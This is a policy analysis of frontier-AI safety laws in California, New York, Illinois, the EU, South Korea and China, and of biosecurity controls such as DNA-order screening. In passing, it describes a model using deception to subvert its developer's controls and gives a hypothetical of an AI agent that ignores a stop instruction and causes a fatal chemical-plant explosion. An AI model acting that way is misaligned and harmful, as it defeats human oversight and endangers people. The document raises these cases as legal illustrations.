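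Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" the developer specifies. These summaries are confidential. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

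The law requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- theft of, unauthorised access to or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, that results in death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

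Only the last kind can require a report before any harm has occurred. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public will see only anonymised totals, in a report due each year from January 2027.

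The whistleblower rules in SB 53 protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law's requirements. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees in other roles, such as sales, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

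These protections matter because the state does little checking of its own. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The criticism seems fair, because although the Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, SB 53 does not provide for inspections like those under the American pathogen rules.

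Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report a fatal loss of control would breach the law, but the chapter sets no fine for it, so its duty to report is barely binding unless another statute penalizes the breach.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much stricter than SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments removed the annual audit, whistleblower protections, and a ban on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum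 penalties by 90 percent.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement of its ownership and paid a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, has broad power to make further rules, which California's Office of Emergency Services lacks. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

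Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

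The audit is an improvement because it checks the developer's claims before anything goes wrong. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, not whether its models are safe, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties from 2028 |
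| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Specific whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Statement of ownership | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard because developers of frontier models will operate in all three states. It counts the anonymous reporting channel among Illinois's additions, but SB 53 already requires one. SB 53 also gives whistleblowers favourable rules of evidence and a chance to recover their legal fees, and the Illinois section includes neither.

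No other state seems to have enacted such a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in October, covers only these three. Connecticut's SB 5 comes closest. It uses the same thresholds, but its frontier provisions are limited to whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). Those provisions took effect on 1 October 2026.

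California's frontier rules currently do not require even large developers to hire an auditor, but two bills that Newsom signed in September 2026 prepare for audits. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and, as CIO Dive reports, sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It explicitly does not require developers to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case, which gives developers some reason to get audited voluntarily. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit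 requirements.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without a numerical threshold for harm like the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on a model.

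That definition is vague, but Recital 110 gives examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, lower barriers to developing weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, unintended loss of control, models that copy themselves, and harm to democratic processes. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties. This one shows that lawmakers meant the term to cover much more than sudden disasters with many casualties.

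Article 51 determines which models are covered. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks, though the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria such as the number of users, and it can change the threshold. These powers make the EU rule better suited than the state laws to deal with a small but dangerous model, provided the Commission identifies it.

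Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to do four things:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

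The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer under Article 101 for an intentional or negligent breach, up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the market. None of the three American state laws gives an authority comparable power over a dangerous model.

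### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not explain how much testing is enough or which risks to test for. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, answers these questions in its chapter on safety and security. Developers that sign the chapter agree to assess four specified risks in every case:

- CBRN uplift;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure;
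- harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their models might pose. The cyber category includes helping human attackers, for instance by finding software flaws or writing code to exploit them, so it covers the supervised attacks that the American definition would probably miss. SB 53 has no counterpart to the harmful manipulation category.

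Before releasing a new model that is good at chemistry, for example, a developer first identifies the ways the model could cause harm, such as helping someone make a nerve agent. It analyses that risk using tests, expert judgment and modelling of how an attack might unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with criteria it set in advance, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, or does not release the model. It describes all this in a report to the AI Office and keeps monitoring the model after release.

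Signing the code gives a developer a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 and affects how the Commission supervises the developer. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and it takes commitments under the code into account when setting fines. A developer that does not sign has to show that it complies by other adequate means and can expect more requests for information. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

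The code lets each developer write its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a cautious company and a reckless one could get the same results from the same tests and reach opposite decisions. The EU's AI Office can examine their reasoning and object, but SB 53 gives no one the specific job of judging whether a developer's thresholds are too lax.

### An example: 40 deaths and $0.9 billion in damage

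Suppose an AI agent based on a frontier model helps run a chemical plant. It ignores an instruction to stop, and the resulting explosion kills 40 people and causes $900 million in damage. Nobody else is seriously injured.

This incident falls below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe because it caused fewer than 51 casualties and no more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not combine the two figures, so being close to both limits makes no difference. If 11 survivors had been seriously injured, the total would have reached 51 casualties and passed the threshold.

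Two months later, an agent based on the same model causes an identical explosion at another plant. Together, the two explosions kill 80 people and cause $1.8 billion in damage, well above both limits. But SB 53 requires the harm to arise from a single incident, and each explosion alone falls short. The law does not define "single incident". A lawyer could argue that two failures with the same cause are one incident, but that would be difficult when the explosions happened at different plants two months apart.

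California nevertheless requires the developer to report both explosions, because any loss of control that causes even one death is a critical safety incident. The 50-casualty threshold therefore matters less for reporting a loss of control than for planning, since the developer's framework only has to address risks of catastrophic size. After the first explosion, the developer would also find it harder to claim that a larger one was unforeseeable.

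The result is less clear if a person causes the deaths. Suppose someone follows a chatbot's expert advice, makes a nerve agent and kills 40 people. The developer hasn't lost control of the model and nobody has stolen it, so the attack is reportable only if the harm resulted from a catastrophic risk that materialised. The developer could argue that 40 deaths are too few. The Attorney General could reply that the definition concerns a foreseeable risk of more than 50 casualties, and that an attack which might easily have killed hundreds realised that risk even though it killed 40. The text doesn't settle the question, but the Attorney General's reading seems better because otherwise the duty to report would depend partly on how quickly the victims received medical care.

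If both explosions happened in the EU, the developer would have to report each one, whether a disobedient agent or a human attacker caused it. The AI Act counts an event as a serious incident if it leads directly or indirectly to even one death. A signatory to the code of practice must file its first report of a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the event seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

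Under the EU definition, the explosions could reveal a systemic risk without reaching a minimum total of harm. The Commission would consider whether the failure comes from the model's advanced capabilities and could recur in other products built on it. The second explosion would be strong evidence that it could recur, so the two explosions together would help to prove a single risk, even though SB 53 treats them as separate events.

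If a large developer concealed both explosions, California's maximum penalty for failing to report would be $2 million. If New York's law applied, its maximum would be $4 million because the second violation carries a higher limit. In the EU, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's Framework Act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies whose AI systems exceed a computing threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds further criteria.

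As written, the Act's duty to mitigate is stronger than anything in SB 53, but the Act sets no fine for breaching Article 32 itself. The ministry can fine a company only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That amount is negligible for a large developer, so the duty's effect depends mainly on the ministry's orders and on companies' desire to stay on good terms with the government.

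China amended its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI for the first time, effective 1 January 2026. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and assessment. The article is binding, but it does not require developers to do anything about catastrophic risks.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is much more specific than the country's Cybersecurity Law. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that people could lose control of advanced systems, and it recommends countermeasures. But the framework is only guidance, and the Cybersecurity Law contains no specific duty to prevent loss of control. China's binding rules for public chatbots, which include security assessments before some of them launch, concentrate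 on content and social stability.

### Duties to reduce a risk and duties to describe it

Most duties in the American state laws require a developer to describe risks to the public or the state, through transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of internal assessments. A developer could conclude in its transparency report that a new model posed a serious catastrophic risk and release it the same day without breaching the reporting duty.

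The main exception is the duty to follow the safety framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge until two outside teams have failed to get past its safeguards. If the developer releases the model after only one team has tried, it breaches SB 53 and risks a penalty. But a competitor whose framework requires only an internal review can legally release the same model after that review.

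SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a framework cannot be completely empty. But the law sets no minimum standard for the mitigation. A developer can also weaken a promise in its framework. It must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to accept the justification. The law can therefore punish a cautious developer for breaking a strict promise and not punish a careless one that never made it.

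Lawmakers have a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. Tests for dangerous capabilities are still unreliable, and a fixed standard might soon be out of date or require the wrong safeguards. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies, and the ban on misleading statements makes it risky for companies to exaggerate. But disclosure reduces a risk only if someone acts on the information, and a company under pressure to release before its rivals may decide to accept some bad publicity. According to SB 53's own findings, collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", which the law encourages but does not directly require.

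The EU AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks and secure their models, and the Commission can enforce both duties. South Korea also requires risk mitigation, but its penalty is much weaker. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have gone further in one respect, by prohibiting the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

California may yet move in that direction. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for new legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

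## Biological weapons: AI statutes, biosecurity law and treaties

Biological weapons were illegal long before AI, and the older laws apply whether or not the offender used a chatbot. Anyone who makes a biological weapon in the United States can go to prison for life, while a developer that breaks its own safety framework risks a fine. But most of the older laws apply only once someone has a pathogen, a piece of controlled equipment or a plan advanced enough to count as an attempt.

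To carry out a biological attack, someone has to decide to attack, find the information, obtain materials, produce the agent and release it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) divides this "biorisk chain" into seven steps, all of which must succeed. Different laws apply at different steps, and two international agreements require countries to have many of these laws.

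### What the treaties require

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban applies "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers a virus designed with an AI model. Nearly every country has joined. Members must outlaw these activities on their own territory and may not help other states acquire such weapons. The convention binds only states, so a company that releases an AI model has corresponding duties only if national law creates them.

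The convention's main weakness is that nobody verifies compliance. The chemical weapons treaty has an organisation of about 500 staff that inspects factories, while the biological convention has a support unit of about four people. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia did not admit this until 1992.

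Negotiators spent years drafting a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would fail to detect violations and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The first objection has some merit, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and a weapons programme can be small. AI may make verification even harder, since design work on a computer leaves little for an inspector to find.

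A state that suspects a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an inquiry.

The Biological Weapons Convention was written mainly to cover governments. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, covers terrorists and other private actors, and it binds every UN member. Each state must make it a crime for such actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for anyone to help them do so. It must also control "related materials", which include technology on its national control lists. A country that put certain biological AI models on such a list would therefore have to control them, but the resolution does not require it to list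 them. A UN committee reviews countries' reports and offers help, but it cannot punish a country with weak laws.

### Intention and information

In the United States, intending to start an epidemic is not in itself a crime. Agreeing on a plan with someone else can be conspiracy, and the main federal statute on biological weapons, 18 U.S.C. 175, also covers threats and attempts. An attempt requires a substantial step towards the crime. Asking a chatbot about pathogens would probably not be enough on its own, though prosecutors could later use the conversation to prove intent.

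The information is mostly legal to publish and read. Another federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent crime or knows that the student plans one. A developer whose chatbot answers millions of strangers normally has neither that intent nor that knowledge. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 applies earlier, since a person can go to prison just for collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless they have a reasonable excuse. But this offence covers the person who collects the information and requires nothing of a developer before release.

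Frontier-model laws add most at this stage, because the older laws don't require developers to find out what users could learn from their models. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must assess before release how much a model could help someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. California's SB 53 requires large developers to cover expert-level help with such weapons in their safety frameworks. These duties apply whether or not any user ever commits a crime.

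The frontier-model laws offer less protection once a particular user looks dangerous. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a user asking alarming questions does not count as one. The developer may ban the user or call the police, but SB 53 creates no general duty to do either. The user could also switch to an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

### Pathogens, equipment and exports

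The man needs something physical to go further. If he wants a listed pathogen, the American pathogen rules prohibit him from possessing one without registration and security screening. Britain has a similar system under its Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which lets the police inspect laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and lets ministers bar individuals from access.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, covers far more of biosecurity in a single statute. It bans biological weapons and sorts biotechnology research by risk. Only institutions established in China may carry out high-risk and medium-risk research, and they must get approval or notify the authorities. Individuals may not buy or possess the equipment and biological materials on the state's control list. The law therefore puts binding limits on private laboratory work that may never apply to an American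 who has no federal funding and no listed pathogen.

Export controls apply when goods or technology cross a border. The Australia Group, an informal group of more than 40 governments, agrees on common lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment. The lists are not binding, but members put them into national law, and exporters who break that law can be prosecuted. The EU does this through its 2021 dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the regulation lists some biotechnology items but no biological AI models. They suggest adding such models, but concede that an export control would not stop a malicious user inside the EU.

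Lists work well for existing organisms that someone has to hand over, but less well when a buyer can order genetic material to specification. This is why so much recent lawmaking concerns the companies that make DNA.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order synthetic DNA online. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, it asks questions and may refuse the sale. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these suppliers as one of the few points where a digital design has to be turned into physical material. In June 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies joined biosecurity experts in an open letter asking the US government to require screening.

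Many DNA suppliers also want mandatory screening. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, a supplier whose company follows an industry protocol, calls that protocol "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, and a supplier that skips it may win the customer, so a company that screens properly has a commercial reason to want the same rule for its competitors. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists the risk of regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the policy's challenges, though a commercial motive does not make the suppliers' argument wrong.

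The United States has moved some way towards mandatory rules. For years it relied on guidance, such as recommendations from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness arm, that suppliers verify their customers and keep records. A 2024 White House framework tied screening to federal research funding, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The replacement, a national policy called NSTM-6, was released on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It takes full effect in October 2027.

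NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security nonprofit the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main duties. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must:

- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
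- check its customers;
- report orders that raise concern;
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test suppliers by trying to get past their checks.

The penalties are substantial enough to give universities good reason to police their own staff. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. Compliance is also a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government and allows it to recover up to three times its losses.

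But these requirements depend on federal funding. From October 2027, a university group with a government grant must use a certified supplier. A privately funded startup can buy the same sequence from a supplier that has never screened an order, and neither the startup nor the supplier breaches the policy. Certified suppliers may well screen all their customers, because running two systems is inconvenient, but NTI notes that nothing requires them to.

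Biosecurity experts gave the policy cautious praise. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of reporting by the journal *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines already in use. NIST has a great deal to build in under a year, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Without the money, the certificates could mean little. A later president could also rewrite the policy without Congress.

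Congress could close most of these gaps. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741) would apply to everyone who sells synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to customers in the United States, including foreign suppliers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. Suppliers would share information, in a form that protects customers' privacy, to help detect orders split between several companies, which no supplier can reliably detect alone. Auditors would test suppliers at random. The Attorney General could sue individuals who violate the law for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000.

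S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House are still bills. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the new Congress to combine the two.

California enacted its gene synthesis law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date that CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, gives for bills signed in 2026 unless they are urgent or deal with taxes or the budget. It applies to suppliers of synthetic DNA and manufacturers of the machines that make it, regardless of who funds their customers.

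AB 1864's practical force is harder to judge. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1864* (2026), the May 2026 version would have barred sales by companies that did not follow the 2024 federal framework. NSTM-6 has since replaced that framework. GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), a summary from October, describes a more flexible standard based on federal law, regulations or guidance. The May version also set a civil penalty of up to $1,000, according to the California Senate Committee on Health's *AB 1864* (2026). If that figure is in the final law, a supplier could lose more by refusing one large order than by paying the fine.

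A New York bill on gene synthesis providers and manufacturers passed the Assembly on 23 March 2026 and went to the Senate's health committee (PRIA, *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers and manufacturers*).

The European Commission proposed an EU Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes biosecurity duties for suppliers of synthetic DNA, but Qureshi and colleagues describe the EU's initiatives in this area as still at an early stage. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. China's Biosecurity Law controls laboratories and listed materials but contains no specific duty to check DNA orders against a list of dangerous sequences.

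| Measure | Whom it would bind or binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US policy NSTM-6 | Recipients of federal life-science funding; suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued, in full force from October 2027 |
| US bill S. 3741 | All suppliers to customers in the US | Bill |
| California AB 1864 | Suppliers and equipment manufacturers in the state's market | Enacted, law from 1 January 2027 |
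| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers in the EU | Proposal |
| UK screening guidance | Nobody | Voluntary guidance |
| China's Biosecurity Law | Laboratories, researchers, buyers of listed items | In force, without a specific duty to screen DNA orders |

The differences between countries matter because DNA is easy to mail across borders. According to ChinaTalk, China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and customers could avoid an American rule by ordering from a country with looser rules. S. 3741 would partly address this by covering foreign companies that sell to American customers, but it would not cover an attacker based elsewhere.

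Better coverage would not make the screening itself reliable. Software that compares orders with known threats works best when a new threat resembles an old one, and Gammack warns that AI can produce dangerous sequences that look unlike anything in the database. Microsoft researchers demonstrated this problem in 2025 and worked with suppliers on a software update that fixed most of it. NSTM-6 and S. 3741 both sensibly leave the technical standards to an agency that can revise them, because a law that prescribed today's method would soon be out of date.

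### Production and release

Criminal law applies in full once someone starts to make a biological weapon. Under 18 U.S.C. 175, knowingly developing, producing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon carries a sentence of up to life in prison. The definition of an agent includes engineered and synthetic organisms, so the law applies whether the agent is natural or was designed by a scientist or an AI model. Possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that research or another peaceful purpose cannot reasonably justify is a separate offence, with a sentence of up to ten years, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned an attack. In Britain, the Biological Weapons Act 1974 also allows a life sentence.

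This is about as strong as a legal prohibition can be, since it names the danger explicitly, binds everyone, and applies before anyone falls ill. But unlike the pathogen rules, it does not provide for laboratory inspections. Enforcement depends on the police learning about work done in places like a private garage, and a tip would most likely come from a supplier or colleague. Someone with legitimate laboratory access would be harder to notice and would need much less help from AI.

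After an attacker releases a pathogen, the law can do little except punish him and limit the damage. He faces charges of murder and terrorism if investigators can identify him, but the threat of prison may not deter someone prepared to die in the attack. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement under the World Health Organization, oblige states to report outbreaks that might become international emergencies.

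These criminal laws are of little use against a government. A state that runs a weapons programme is unlikely to prosecute its own scientists, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. AI might help such a programme more than it helps a novice, because the state already has laboratories and trained staff.

### Why the frontier-model laws miss ESM3

AI models other than chatbots could also help. ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, is a biological design tool, a model trained on proteins instead of ordinary text. A user enters part of a protein's description, such as a fragment of its sequence, its shape or its function, and the model predicts the rest. Researchers can use it to explore thousands of candidate proteins on a computer before testing any in a laboratory, which may speed up the search for new medicines. Anyone can download the smallest version, which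 has 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The two larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, run on the company's service, which filters requests.

ESM3 falls well below the training-compute thresholds in the frontier-model laws. Its reported training compute is 1.07 × 10^24 operations. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is more than nine times that amount, and the threshold in the American state laws is about 93 times.

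The downloadable version is probably much smaller still. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the figure of 1.07 × 10^24 to that version, but a common rule of thumb suggests otherwise. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data, and the paper gives 771 billion tokens:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

This estimate is less than a hundredth of the reported figure, which fits the 98-billion-parameter version far better. The correction matters because the Commission's guidelines use another threshold, 10^23, to indicate whether a model is general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues believe that even the smallest ESM3 exceeds that threshold, but on this estimate it falls well short.

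The American laws cover only models trained with more compute than ESM3, so they do not apply to it however dangerous it may be. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can also designate smaller models, and Qureshi and colleagues argue that it could bring ESM3 under the Act in two steps.

The Commission would first have to treat ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not say whether many tasks within one field are enough. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their shapes and suggest what they do, and other software can build on its results. The smallest ESM3 model also meets the criteria in Recital 98, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as general.

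The Commission could then designate it as a model with systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b). Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for such a decision, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. Qureshi and colleagues think this suggests that lawmakers had biological risks in mind.

There are good reasons to doubt the first step. The Commission's guidelines cover models that generate language, as text or speech, or that turn text into images or video. They exclude models trained only for narrow purposes such as chess, the weather or physical systems. Recital 99 also gives models that handle text, images, audio and video as its examples. The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII could mean only that a general chatbot deserves closer attention if it can also handle proteins. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Commission could change them without new legislation,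 but for now they weigh against that step. Qureshi and colleagues themselves conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 today. They propose designation as a remedy, preferably combined with revised guidelines. Amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a specialised model directly would be more reliable, but it would take years.

The case for covering ESM3 depends on how much it would help an attacker. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could make four of the seven steps in their chain easier, including design and weaponisation. They based this on the model's documentation and did not test it, and they acknowledge that the chain compresses practical obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding detection, into one step. Peppin and colleagues, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025), disagree and think current biological tools are unlikely to add much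 to the real-world risk. EvolutionaryScale removed many virus and toxin sequences from the training data of the downloadable version, which should make it less useful to an attacker, although further training might restore some of the lost capability.

Part of the disagreement is about how the odds of separate steps combine. In an invented example, an attacker with an even chance at each of seven independent steps succeeds about 0.8 percent of the time. If a tool raises his chance at four of them from 50 to 60 percent, his overall chance roughly doubles to 1.6 percent, which supports the worry about modest help at many points. But if laboratory production is one of the other three steps and has a one in a thousand chance of success, the same tool only raises his overall odds from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 31,000. This is why it matters so much whether laboratory work is still a serious barrier.

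### How much AI helps in practice

The best direct test of that barrier is a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 and published in 2026. Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. One group could use the internet and the AI models of the time, and the other could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 percent) in the other group. The models therefore did not make most novices competent virologists.

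AI may still have helped, because with so few successes the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the main measure. The AI group did somewhat better on four of five individual tasks. The estimated improvement on a typical task was 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest handicap) to 2.62 (more than double the success rate).

SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that one cause of this result was the models' frequent incorrect advice, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports. The usual explanation for such results is a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at a bench and cannot get from text. The finding makes the result less reassuring for the future, because better models can correct bad advice fairly quickly, whereas learning bench skills still takes just as long.

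Developers' tests have produced more worrying results, partly because they examine a different stage. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, was one of the models whose developers added safeguards that year as a precaution. In one of Anthropic's tests, participants with the model wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those of participants with only the internet. This does not contradict the trial, because a good plan is much easier to produce than a working weapon. In November 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 had not reached its next threshold, which concerns help to state programmes, but said that it was getting harder to be confident of this. Developers have commercial reasons to play down dangers and some reason to advertise their models' power, so these judgements would be more credible if outsiders could repeat the tests.

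The evidence suggests that AI helps with information sooner than with laboratory work. For now, therefore, laws on materials and production still provide an important part of the protection. Because help with laboratory work may come later, evidence from mid-2025 is a poor basis for deciding that a law written for later models is unnecessary.

### Whether biosecurity law makes AI rules unnecessary

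Some people would leave the whole problem to biosecurity law. They could argue that every attacker must eventually handle physical material, so a rule at that stage works whichever AI model the attacker used, including foreign models, specialised models and models with their safeguards removed. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (Franz, 2026) argues for universal DNA screening on economic as well as security grounds, and ChinaTalk points out that the cost falls mainly on DNA suppliers, with little effect on AI development.

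The argument about ESM3 supports this view. A screening law would apply to an order for a dangerous protein whether or not the Commission decided that the model used to design it was general-purpose, and no court would need to interpret "significant generality". For specialised design tools, better screening would probably achieve more in the short term than stretching the EU AI Act to cover them.

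But the screening law this argument depends on does not exist yet. As of December 2026, no American federal rule requires a supplier to screen an order from a private customer, and neither the EU nor Britain has a binding rule in force. Even a complete system would not cover every route, since, as Gronvall notes in 王's account, people can modify organisms in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. She regards screening as one of many tools and also wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

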